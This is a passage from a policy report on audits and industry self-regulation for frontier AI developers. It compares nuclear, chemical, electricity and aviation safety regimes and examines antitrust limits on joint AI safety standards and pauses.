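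One alternative is to pool the fees and have someone other than the audited company assign the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a test of this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Later they also paid auditors for accuracy. The auditors became about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

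This is the strongest evidence for changing how auditors get paid, although the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Remeasuring smoke from a chimney is also easier than rechecking a judgment about AI safeguards. The idea has political opponents too. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign credit-rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law replaced the requirement with a study, and the SEC never adopted the system.

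The Federation of American Scientists proposes avoiding developers' money by having federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, carry out the secret assessments under the June executive order. These centres' contracts restrict outside work. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The plan is practical because the centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff, but they would depend on the government for funding. A developer in a dispute with the government, as Anthropic was in June, might reasonably want an assessor that depended on neither.

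Another remedy is public oversight of the auditors. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Some foreign governments blocked its inspectors, so Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail or had weak financial controls. This suggests that the prospect of inspection makes auditors tougher even when the client still pays them.

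Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI, with government approval of its standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. According to DLA Piper, a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has ordered a study of the idea.

李 reports that SAFA's planned qualifications would cover both audit organisations and individual auditors. They would help developers find competent auditors before the Illinois deadline. But if developers control SAFA, the companies under audit could decide who may audit them, and an audit firm that had published a damaging report would have reason to worry about its accreditation. SAFA could reduce this problem by letting a public body approve its criteria and hear appeals.

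### When an official could rely on an audit

An AAL-2 audit should usually be enough for an official to accept a claim about what a company did, such as how long it tested a model, without checking it again. This assumes that someone other than the developer assigned the auditor, the official can read the full report, and the report still applies to the version on sale. The audit also has to use a precise common standard, or the official will have to work out what each company's "pass" means.

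The official should still recheck a small part of the evidence. Suppose an auditor reports the results of 100 tests and ten of those results are false. If the agency reruns 20 of the tests, chosen at random, it has about a 90% chance of picking at least one with a false result. An auditor who knows the agency will do this has a good reason to be careful.

An audit isn't enough to support a claim that a model can't help someone cause mass deaths. Auditors can't yet rule out deception by a developer, and a mistake could be catastrophic, so the government should keep running its own tests of the most dangerous capabilities. With a current audit of Fable 5, the Commerce Department could have learned within hours on 12 June how Anthropic had tested the model's safeguards. Officials would still have needed their own experts to judge how much harm Amazon's new jailbreak could do.

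## What other industries show

Few common standards or outside audits are in force for frontier AI yet, so nobody can measure whether they make it safer. The nuclear, chemical, electricity and aviation industries have shared safety regulation with government for decades. In each, a disaster either led to the arrangement or exposed a serious flaw in it.

### Nuclear power and INPO

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the cooling water. A presidential commission put much of the blame on poor training. By the end of that year, the utilities that owned American reactors had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sets standards above the legal minimum and inspects its members' plants.

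The utilities had an unusually strong reason to cooperate, because a second meltdown could have turned the public against all of them. Federal law also requires every reactor owner to help pay if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers. Jack Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and writes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

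To review a plant, INPO sends a team of its own staff and experienced people from other utilities. The team spends about two weeks there, watches the operators work and gives the plant a grade. According to slides from the think tank CSIS, the reports are confidential, but the grade affects the plant's insurance premium. INPO can also take a stubborn case to the company's board, which may replace the company's executives. Some members resisted INPO in its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority.

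INPO's pressure did not always work by itself. INPO had criticised Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years without much effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then told the owner's board that the recovery plan didn't deal with the failings of top management, and the company's leaders soon left. The board took INPO seriously once the plant was earning nothing and needed the NRC's permission to restart.

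Nuclear safety did improve. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000. In 2009 the industry told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee that radiation from American commercial plants had injured no member of the public in over 50 years. That is weaker evidence, because serious accidents are so rare that a careless industry might also have avoided one. It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the NRC tightened its own rules after 1979 and every American reactor operator belonged to INPO, which left no non-members for comparison.

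### How INPO's training standard became law

In January 1983 a new law gave the NRC 12 months to establish training requirements through "regulations, or other appropriate Commission regulatory guidance". The NRC's staff proposed a rule in February 1984. By then INPO had begun accrediting utilities' training programmes, and its retiring president, Eugene Wilkinson, warned that a rule would stop most of that work, according to the NRC's own history, *Training and Qualification*. The industry argued that under a rule companies would settle for meeting the legal minimum.

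The Commission largely gave way after the utilities promised to have ten key training programmes at each existing plant ready for accreditation by the end of 1985. In March 1985 it published a policy statement that endorsed INPO's accreditation and held off new rules for two years. INPO's next president said that utilities which missed the deadlines would "suffer considerable public embarrassment". By early 1986 INPO had accredited 131 programmes at 31 sites. NRC staff checked these results by watching INPO's teams at work and auditing the training at eight utilities. In 1988 the NRC concluded that accreditation was effective and republished the policy with minor changes.

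The consumer group Public Citizen sued and won. In the D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1990), Chief Judge Patricia Wald held that Congress had ordered the agency to set requirements, whereas the policy statement contained only suggestions. The NRC had argued that its close oversight turned the statement into a requirement in practice. But its lawyer conceded that it could not penalise a plant for ignoring the statement and would have to prove that the plant was unsafe under some other rule. Wald wrote that most plants might well comply voluntarily, but that to call this a requirement "is to mock the word". When the industry argued that binding rules would weaken self-regulation, she told it to take the argument to Congress.

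The NRC's staff then drafted a detailed rule, which the commissioners unanimously rejected as "highly prescriptive". The rule they adopted in 1993 requires plants to base training on a systematic analysis of each job. The NRC said accredited programmes that followed INPO's criteria would comply, so little had to change at the plants. But the NRC could now enforce the rule directly, and it planned to end the discretion its inspectors had used under the 1985 statement. INPO also let the NRC put the accreditation criteria in a public reading room.

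This is the best precedent for the AI companies' argument. The industry wrote a standard, the regulator checked that it worked, and the final rule told companies what would satisfy the government. But that rule came 14 years after the accident, and it took an act of Congress and a lawsuit by an outsider to get it. Like the NRC in 1985, a federal agency that merely endorsed SAFA's standards would have no power to penalise a developer for ignoring them. The developer would have little protection either, because an agency can usually abandon a policy statement much more easily than a regulation.

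### Chemicals and Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In the United States, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between companies. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider unsafe. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted such a programme, Responsible Care, in the late 1980s and required every member to join.

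Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste and emissions but didn't specify by how much, so each company set its own target, much as AI developers set their own thresholds. Members graded their own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled nobody in the programme's first decade.

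The best-known study of the programme is by King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, which appeared in 2000. It covers 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The data came from the toxic emissions that plants must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in a given year, and scored each plant by the difference:

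relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than its peers. Each firm's score was the average for its plants, weighted by their size.

Dirtier, larger and better-known firms were more likely to join. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 points a year. That gap is small, about 6% of the typical spread between firms, but statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own record, though that test is weak because it relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study therefore provides no evidence that Responsible Care reduced its members' pollution, and only limited evidence that it made things worse.

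The industry as a whole got cleaner faster after the programme began. By the study's firm-level estimates, the yearly cut in emissions grew by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about two among members. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. They also admit that members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully.

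Membership of Responsible Care might even have made it easier to pollute. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three ways such programmes go wrong. Poor performers join to hide among better companies, members stop trying once they have joined, and outsiders benefit from the industry's improved reputation without contributing to it. The first two fit the results for Responsible Care.

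A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reached a similar conclusion. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted statistically for the fact that firms chose whether to join. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of that decline.

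*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two economists, found that the programme did reduce accidents, by 2.99 a year per 100 plants using one method and 0.66 using another. The size of the effect is uncertain, but both estimates show a benefit. The difference between accidents and pollution makes sense, because an explosion destroys the owner's equipment and injures its staff, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. This suggests AI companies will follow a common standard more willingly on problems that hurt them directly, such as theft of model weights, than on harms that fall mainly on strangers.

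### Certification of Responsible Care

Critics blamed the programme's results on the lack of outside checks. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes how a campaign group tried in 1992 to ask 192 participating plants nine questions about policies they were supposed to make public. Only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered all nine. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the group repeated its experiment two years later, only 25% of the plants were willing and able to share the required information. From 2005 the association required certification by independent auditors, renewed every three years.

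Researchers have found little effect from third-party certification, which should have been the programme's means of enforcement. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with other companies across 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible change in emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period. Both studies could have missed a small benefit but probably would have detected a large one.

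Certification checked whether companies had a sound management system, which a plant can have without committing to a particular level of pollution. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness in AI. For accidents, a 2014 draft by Li and colleagues offers another possible explanation, that every plant already had its own good reasons to prevent them. Either way, adding auditors to a programme does not guarantee results if companies may still choose their own targets.

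Responsible Care hasn't brought chemical companies stable regulation either. The EPA issued its main rule on preventing chemical accidents in 1996, tightened it in January 2017, removed most of the new requirements in 2019 and tightened it again in 2024. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), proposed in February, would loosen it once more. The changes have followed the politics of successive administrations. Even the requirement for outside audits is in dispute, and the EPA's options include abolishing it at once or keeping a modified version for ten years. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) identifies 14 substantive issues in the proposal.

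The industry still uses Responsible Care to argue for lighter rules. In *ACC Welcomes Chemical Safety Proposal* (2026), the American Chemistry Council supported the EPA's plan and cited decades of success that had helped cut chemical incidents by 80%. That figure doesn't separate the effects of the programme from those of regulation and better technology. Chemical companies have had notice of each change and a chance to comment, which Anthropic did not get in June. But those protections come from the laws that govern the EPA and would exist without Responsible Care.

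### Electricity standards before and after 2003

Power companies share a grid, so one company's mistake can cut off customers hundreds of miles away. After a 1965 blackout across the north-eastern United States, they set up what is now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). It wrote standards for running the grid safely but couldn't enforce them. NERC ran as a voluntary organisation for more than 30 years, according to the *Reliability Explainer* from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate electricity network.

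Voluntary compliance became harder to rely on in the 1990s, when governments opened parts of the electricity industry to competition. A company that paid for extra maintenance could now be undercut by one that didn't. First and Faugust (2025) point out in *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* that draft bills to create a compulsory system already existed in 1998, but Congress didn't pass one.

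On 14 August 2003 power lines in Ohio sagged into trees that the local utility, FirstEnergy, had not kept trimmed. A software fault had silenced the alarms in its control room, so the staff didn't realise what was happening. The failure spread and cut power to about 40 million people in the United States and 10 million in Canada, according to T&D World's *NERC Approved United States Electric Reliability Organization*. American and Canadian investigators found several violations of NERC's standards, but NERC had no authority to fine anyone for them.

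Congress changed this in 2005 by setting up a nearly pure form of co-regulation. NERC still writes the standards, but each one now needs FERC's approval, after which either body can enforce it, as FERC explains. FERC can reject a standard or order NERC to deal with a problem, but it leaves the drafting to NERC.

The decades of voluntary work were useful once the law existed. In 2007 FERC made 83 of NERC's standards compulsory, according to Thomasnet's *FERC Approves NERC Standards to Improve Power Grid*. An agency starting from nothing could hardly have produced so many in two years. But in its 2007 order, FERC also found that many of the standards needed "significant improvement", partly to deal with the causes of the blackout. Voluntary standards that everyone can accept may not be good enough to enforce.

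The United States has not had an uncontrolled blackout on the scale of 2003 since then, but such events were always rare, so this is weak evidence that compulsory standards work. The industry's record on cold weather is better evidence. After a freeze in 2011 caused power cuts in Texas and the south-west, the staff of FERC and of NERC, the industry's private standards body, recommended that companies protect their power plants against the cold. The advice was voluntary, and many companies did too little. In February 2021 a more severe freeze left more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses without power, and over 200 people died. New compulsory standards for cold weather took effect in 2023.

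Compulsory standards also cost companies money. After ten years of them, Power Magazine asked whether the benefits justified the expense of compliance, a reasonable question given how much routine work companies must document. But a power company can now read the standards, comment on changes, contest a penalty and appeal to a court. Of the four industries, electricity most closely matches what AI companies say they want, because a statute limits the regulator as well as the companies.

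### Boeing and the 737 MAX

In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), rather than manufacturers, sets the safety requirements, but Congress lets it delegate much of the checking to manufacturers' employees. The FAA would otherwise need far more engineers. At the time of the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work.

The Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, had new software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane was pointing too steeply upward. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the tail about four times as far as first planned and operate at lower speeds, but didn't properly explain the change to the FAA specialists who needed to know. MCAS also relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an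 Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The House transportation committee's investigation, published in September 2020, found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, a delay that could have been catastrophic in flight. Several employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but none reported it to the agency. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had perceived undue pressure.

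A panel of aviation authorities from several countries had reached similar conclusions in 2019, finding that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments and had too few specialists to put it together. Delegation alone probably doesn't explain the crashes, since air travel became far safer during the decades when the FAA relied on it. FAA engineers might also have missed the flaw if they had done every check themselves, but they never fully saw the system's final design and so could not judge it.

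After the crashes, the FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months and took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new plane. It returned only part of that job to Boeing in 2025. A law passed in 2020 requires the FAA to approve the manufacturer's employees who act on its behalf, and makes it illegal for the manufacturer to interfere with their work. Boeing had relatively predictable oversight for years, but this depended on trust, and the company lost it when that trust collapsed.

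An AI developer can change a model's safeguards in a day, so a private assessor could lose track of a model far faster than the FAA lost track of MCAS. That strengthens the case for audits that expire when a model changes. The assessor's staff also need a protected way to report concerns directly to a public authority.

### The results compared

| Case | What made companies cooperate | Who enforced the rules | Did safety improve? | Was government more predictable? |
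|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: INPO | Three Mile Island and shared liability | Peers and insurers, with the NRC behind them | Yes, though INPO's share is unclear | Yes, especially after the 1993 rule |
| Chemicals: Responsible Care | Bhopal and public distrust | The association, weakly; outside certifiers from 2005 | Fewer accidents in the early years; no benefit found for pollution | No: accident rules kept changing direction |
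| Electricity: voluntary standards | The 1965 blackout and a shared grid | Nobody with power to fine | Not enough to prevent the 2003 blackout | No: there were no binding federal standards |
| Electricity: compulsory standards | The 2005 law | NERC and FERC | Probably, with gaps where advice stayed voluntary | Yes |
| Aviation: Boeing | FAA delegation, with no agreement among companies needed | Boeing employees under FAA oversight | Long-term progress, then two crashes | Until the crashes, then much stricter |

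The two arrangements that did best on predictability, nuclear training after 1993 and electricity after 2005, both combined an industry standard with a binding rule. Responsible Care is the clearest evidence that agreement among companies isn't enough. It had a common code, included nearly all the largest producers and later used independent certifiers, but it had little visible effect on how consistently the government treated its members.

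### Conditions for effective self-regulation

Andrew King, who co-wrote the Responsible Care study, says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes combine pressure from government or campaign groups, impartial checks on compliance and a forum for revising the rules. The four industries suggest a somewhat longer list of conditions, and frontier AI meets only some of them.

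**One company's accident can hurt its whole industry.** The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission concluded that the oil industry's reputation, and perhaps its viability, "ultimately turn on its lowest-performing members". AI developers share some of this risk. Officials restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks after they forced Anthropic's models offline. But developers can also gain from a competitor's trouble, since Fable 5's customers could switch to rival models when it went offline. Unlike reactor owners, AI developers don't have to pay for each other's accidents.

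AI developers are more like the chemical companies, which mainly shared a reputation. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing public perceptions without solving the underlying problem. Congress could give AI developers a stronger common interest by making them share the cost of a catastrophe, and insurers could then demand evidence of safe practice.

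**A regulator in reserve.** King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in the 1990s and described the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice showed the NRC an assessment it had made of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown. The US government showed in June that it can also take an AI model off the market. But the NRC's power helped INPO more because a utility could see that poor safety increased its risk of a shutdown. An AI developer can't know whether meeting SAFA's standards would make another Commerce Department letter less likely. If it wouldn't, the government's power gives companies a reason to stay on good terms with officials but little reason to follow the standards.

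Some industry standards are backed by real sanctions. INPO can affect a plant's insurance and its executives' careers, and NERC and FERC can impose fines. Responsible Care relied mostly on embarrassment. SAFA has announced no sanctions. State laws on safety frameworks carry penalties, but these are small compared with a frontier developer's revenue. Contracts might matter more if they made an unfavourable audit expensive, for example by letting large customers leave without penalty.

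King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", people independent enough to be fair and close enough to know the facts. King and Lenox could study Responsible Care only because the law required members and non-members to report the same emissions in the same way. AI has no equivalent requirement, and Illinois's audits won't produce comparable data while each developer follows its own framework. For researchers in 2030 to find out whether SAFA's members are safer than other companies, governments or the companies themselves need to start collecting comparable data on incidents and safeguard failures at both groups now, before SAFA's rules take effect.

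**Few companies and limited rivalry.** Frontier AI easily meets the first half of this condition, with fewer leading developers than there were reactor owners in 1979. But most of those utilities had regional monopolies and didn't compete for customers, so sharing lessons did them little competitive harm. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* doubted that INPO's model would transfer easily to oil companies, which use more varied technology and have trade secrets to protect. AI companies have the same problem. They may share a jailbreak, since keeping it secret gains them little, but withhold a training method that made a model safer if it also improved the model in other ways.

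In all four industries, companies accepted strong outside enforcement only after a disaster, and frontier AI has had nothing comparable. The government's actions in June shocked developers without causing casualties, and that may be enough to get SAFA started. However, the electricity industry had voluntary standards and draft legislation in 1998, and Congress still didn't pass the law until after a blackout affected 50 million people.

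## Who takes part and what competition law allows

Frontier AI has so few leading developers that three of them could write a standard for the whole industry in a few meetings. Most of the companies left out would be their competitors. A common standard can shut those companies out of the market even when the companies writing it care only about safety, and American courts have dealt with similar cases for decades. Competition law also limits what the companies writing the standard may agree on. In September 2026, four customers sued the leading developers over their talk of a joint slowdown.

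### What an audit costs a small developer

Suppose a standard requires a yearly outside audit and a set of expert tests, which together cost $10 million. Most of that cost is fixed, because the auditors read the same kinds of documents and run the same tests however many customers the developer has.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Cost of audit and tests | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $10 million | 0.02% |
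| $500 million | $10 million | 2% |
| $50 million | $10 million | 20% |

The smallest developer pays a share of its revenue 1,000 times as large as the biggest developer's. If its profit would otherwise be a tenth of its revenue, the audit turns a $5 million profit into a $5 million loss. In practice a small company has fewer models and staff to examine, so its audit should be cheaper. But even a $1 million audit would take 2% of its revenue, 100 times the biggest developer's share.

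Waiting has a similar effect. The 30-day review before release that Hassabis proposed would delay one product among many at a large company, but a start-up that spends $8 million a month and has only one model to sell would lose $8 million while it waits.

The simplest remedy is to charge by revenue. If the largest and smallest developers in the table paid the same percentage into a common fund to cover both their audits, each would pay about 0.04% of its revenue. The small company would owe around $20,000 and the large one the rest of the $20 million. That sum is trivial for the large developer, though it might object to subsidising a competitor. Accepting the arrangement would be good evidence that it wanted the standard for safety's sake.

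### Capture and rivals' costs

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. This is the classic statement of regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. A rule that keeps out newcomers is worth a lot to each established firm, but its cost is spread over millions of customers who hardly notice it, so only the firms organise. One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be stricter where trucks competed most directly with railways, and looser where many farmers owned trucks.

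Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a firm might welcome a rule that costs it money. A company that sells at a loss to ruin a competitor has to hope it can recover the money later. Raising the competitor's costs pays off sooner, and it works even if the competitor stays in business but charges more or sells less. Suppose the large developer in the table spends $10 million on its audit, and smaller firms respond to theirs by raising prices or dropping products. If customers worth $100 million a year move to the large developer and half of that is profit, it gains $50 million, or $40 million after paying for the audit.

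Neither theory requires bad faith. A developer's safety staff will naturally write rules around the methods they know, which are the ones their employer already pays for. But the theories can't be used to show that a particular rule reflects capture, because a good safety rule also costs the most for firms that lack safeguards. A more useful test is whether a cheaper or more neutral rule would give the same protection.

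Large firms also disagree about what benefits them. Meta and Nvidia opposed a new regulator, and Nvidia has a reason to want many developers because it sells chips to them.

### Open-weight developers, start-ups and foreign firms

Developers of open models may face a bigger obstacle than money. A standard might require a developer to block dangerous requests as they arrive, log who uses the model, or withdraw it after a serious jailbreak. An open-weight developer can't do any of this at any price once copies of the model are on other people's computers. For a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, excluding open release may be the right result, because nobody can recall the model. For smaller dangers, the standard should limit how much the model can help an attacker and let the developer choose how to meet that limit. An open-weight developer could then comply by, for example,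 removing dangerous material from the training data.

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* pointed out in July that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts they would need for certification, and that start-ups would find it much harder. If each adaptation of an approved model needs a new audit, a start-up that adapts another company's model for ten customers could also have to pay for ten audits.

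Foreign developers might have to give unreleased models to a body that works with American security agencies, and might fail a secret test without learning why. A Chinese company could hardly agree to these terms, and a French one might not want to. Their governments could respond by setting their own tests, and there would then be more than one standard.

Supporters answer that a capability threshold exempts most small companies. Axios noted that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all want to regulate only the small class of models that could cause catastrophic harm. This answer works for the ordinary start-up, but less well over time, because capabilities get cheaper to develop. Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed how quickly a company outside the leading American group can approach the frontier. A revenue threshold would spare such companies the expense, but might also exempt a small firm with a dangerous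 model. Regulators could use both thresholds, with capability determining which models need a test and revenue determining who pays for it.

李 reports that some people fear open-source developers would have trouble helping to write SAFA's standards. A company that is exempt today may cross the threshold in two years and have to follow rules it had no vote on. SAFA could avoid this by giving exempt companies a say before the rules apply to them.

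### *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube*

Supporters of an industry body also promise independent board members and open consultation. Both are worthwhile, but two Supreme Court cases show how companies can get around them.

In 1971 Hydrolevel, a small company, won an important customer for its device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. Unlike the dominant product, made by McDonnell & Miller, Hydrolevel's had a time delay. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) ran the boiler safety code that most states had adopted, and a McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the relevant subcommittee. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped draft a letter asking ASME whether the code allowed a delay. The chairman then wrote ASME's answer, which implied that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the answer to discourage customers from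 buying it.

In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held ASME liable for a scheme it had neither approved nor gained from, because the two men behind it had used authority that ASME appeared to have given them. Independent directors would probably not have noticed a single letter from a subcommittee. An AI standards body would run the same risk whenever a developer's employee interpreted a test that a competitor had to pass. It should therefore keep such employees away from questions about rival models and publish every interpretation so that others can challenge it.

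*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) arose from a process open to almost anyone. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a model electrical code, which many state and local governments copy into law. In 1980 its members were to vote on whether the code should allow plastic conduit, tubing that protects wires in buildings. Steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied Tube, the largest of these companies, recruited 155 of them. The companies spent more than $100,000 on the effort, directed their voters with walkie-talkies and hand signals, and won 394 to 390.

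Allied Tube had not broken the association's rules, but a jury awarded the plastic conduit maker $3.8 million, which antitrust law tripled. The law lets companies lobby officials for rules that hurt their competitors, and Allied Tube argued that it had in effect done this, because governments adopted the code. The Supreme Court held that this protection did not cover influencing a private association whose members had a financial interest in the outcome.

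Open models compete with closed ones much as plastic conduit competed with steel. If three developers of closed models wrote a SAFA test to exclude open models without a good safety reason, their competitors could sue under antitrust law. But if they persuaded Congress to enact the test, antitrust law would generally protect their lobbying, so courts could do much less about the exclusion.

### What competitors may discuss

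Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal *per se*, so companies can't defend them by citing good motives.

Developers can normally exchange jailbreaks, incident descriptions and testing methods. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, advised in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break it. Competitors should avoid exchanging information about prices, launch dates, customers and plans for buying computing power. Lawfare identifies a harder category, in which companies give each other access to unreleased models or their own safety research. Those exchanges could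 reveal what a rival will sell next. An independent tester could reduce this risk by collecting the material and giving the companies only the safety findings.

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies some protection. Courts must judge their work under the rule of reason, and if a body notifies the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting a project, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, not triple damages. The act would have helped ASME, but it would do less for SAFA because it covers only bodies that meet much the same conditions as OMB's circular. One of those conditions is balance, which a body controlled by three developers would fail. The act also does not protect the companies that take part in a standards body.

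Those companies may find more help in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which offers similar terms to members of joint research ventures, including ventures that test prototypes. The Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, cited that act when it argued that the agencies should presume that joint AI research, testing and validation are lawful.

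### Tests, minimum safeguards and delays

Developers who say they want to "coordinate on safety" could mean at least three kinds of agreement, with very different legal risks.

| Agreement | Example | Legal risk | What makes it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common test | Everyone runs the same 400 hours of attacks and publishes the result | Low | A test biased against a rival technology |
| Minimum safeguards | Nobody releases a model with an unfixed CJS-4 jailbreak | Moderate | Punishing outsiders, or agreeing not to exceed the minimum |
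| Joint delay | Nobody releases a stronger model for three months | High | Firm commitments, mutual checks and penalties |

Companies that use a common test can each decide what to do with the result. Agreeing on minimum safeguards restricts what members may sell, but buyers benefit if the safeguards work, and a court would probably apply the rule of reason. The legal risk grows when companies use a private standard against outsiders. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a maker of gas heaters complained that an industry association had unfairly refused to approve its product and that gas companies then refused to supply fuel to customers who used it. The Supreme Court let the case proceed. Google, Microsoft and Amazon run the largest cloud services, so an agreement among them not to host models without SAFA's approval would look uncomfortably similar to the gas companies' alleged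 refusal.

An agreement to delay development carries the most legal risk because it looks like an agreement to limit output, a standard example of a *per se* violation. A shared perplexity limit could raise the same problem, since companies would promise each other not to make better products. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem.

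The antitrust risk depends on how firmly the companies commit. If each one decides alone whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge. If they sign a pact, a court might find it illegal *per se*. Each could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers that easier to defend, although one firm's failed test would still hold back another firm's product. The commitments, notices, checks and penalties that would make a pause work are also the evidence a plaintiff would need.

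Safety may not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that bidding on price would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, whose worst risks fall on people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers would have to recommend relying on that leniency, at the risk of years of litigation and triple damages if the company lost.

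### European and British law

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on competition law treat standard-setting as normally lawful if anyone in the market can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and outsiders can access it on fair terms. British guidance from the same year takes nearly the same approach. SAFA could meet these conditions with a simple voluntary test, but restricted membership or a compulsory minimum would need a fuller justification.

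A case against car makers shows where the authorities stop being lenient. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although all three had the technology. Daimler escaped a fine because it reported the scheme. The Commission did not object to some of their other technical cooperation, such as a common design for the filler neck of the cleaning-fluid tank.

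In April 2025 the Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority fined car makers again, about €458 million and £78 million respectively. Among other things, the companies had agreed not to advertise what share of a car could be recycled, even when it exceeded the legal minimum. AI developers that agree on a minimum of 400 hours of testing should therefore leave every member free to do 800 and to advertise it, so that the minimum doesn't become an agreement not to compete on safety.

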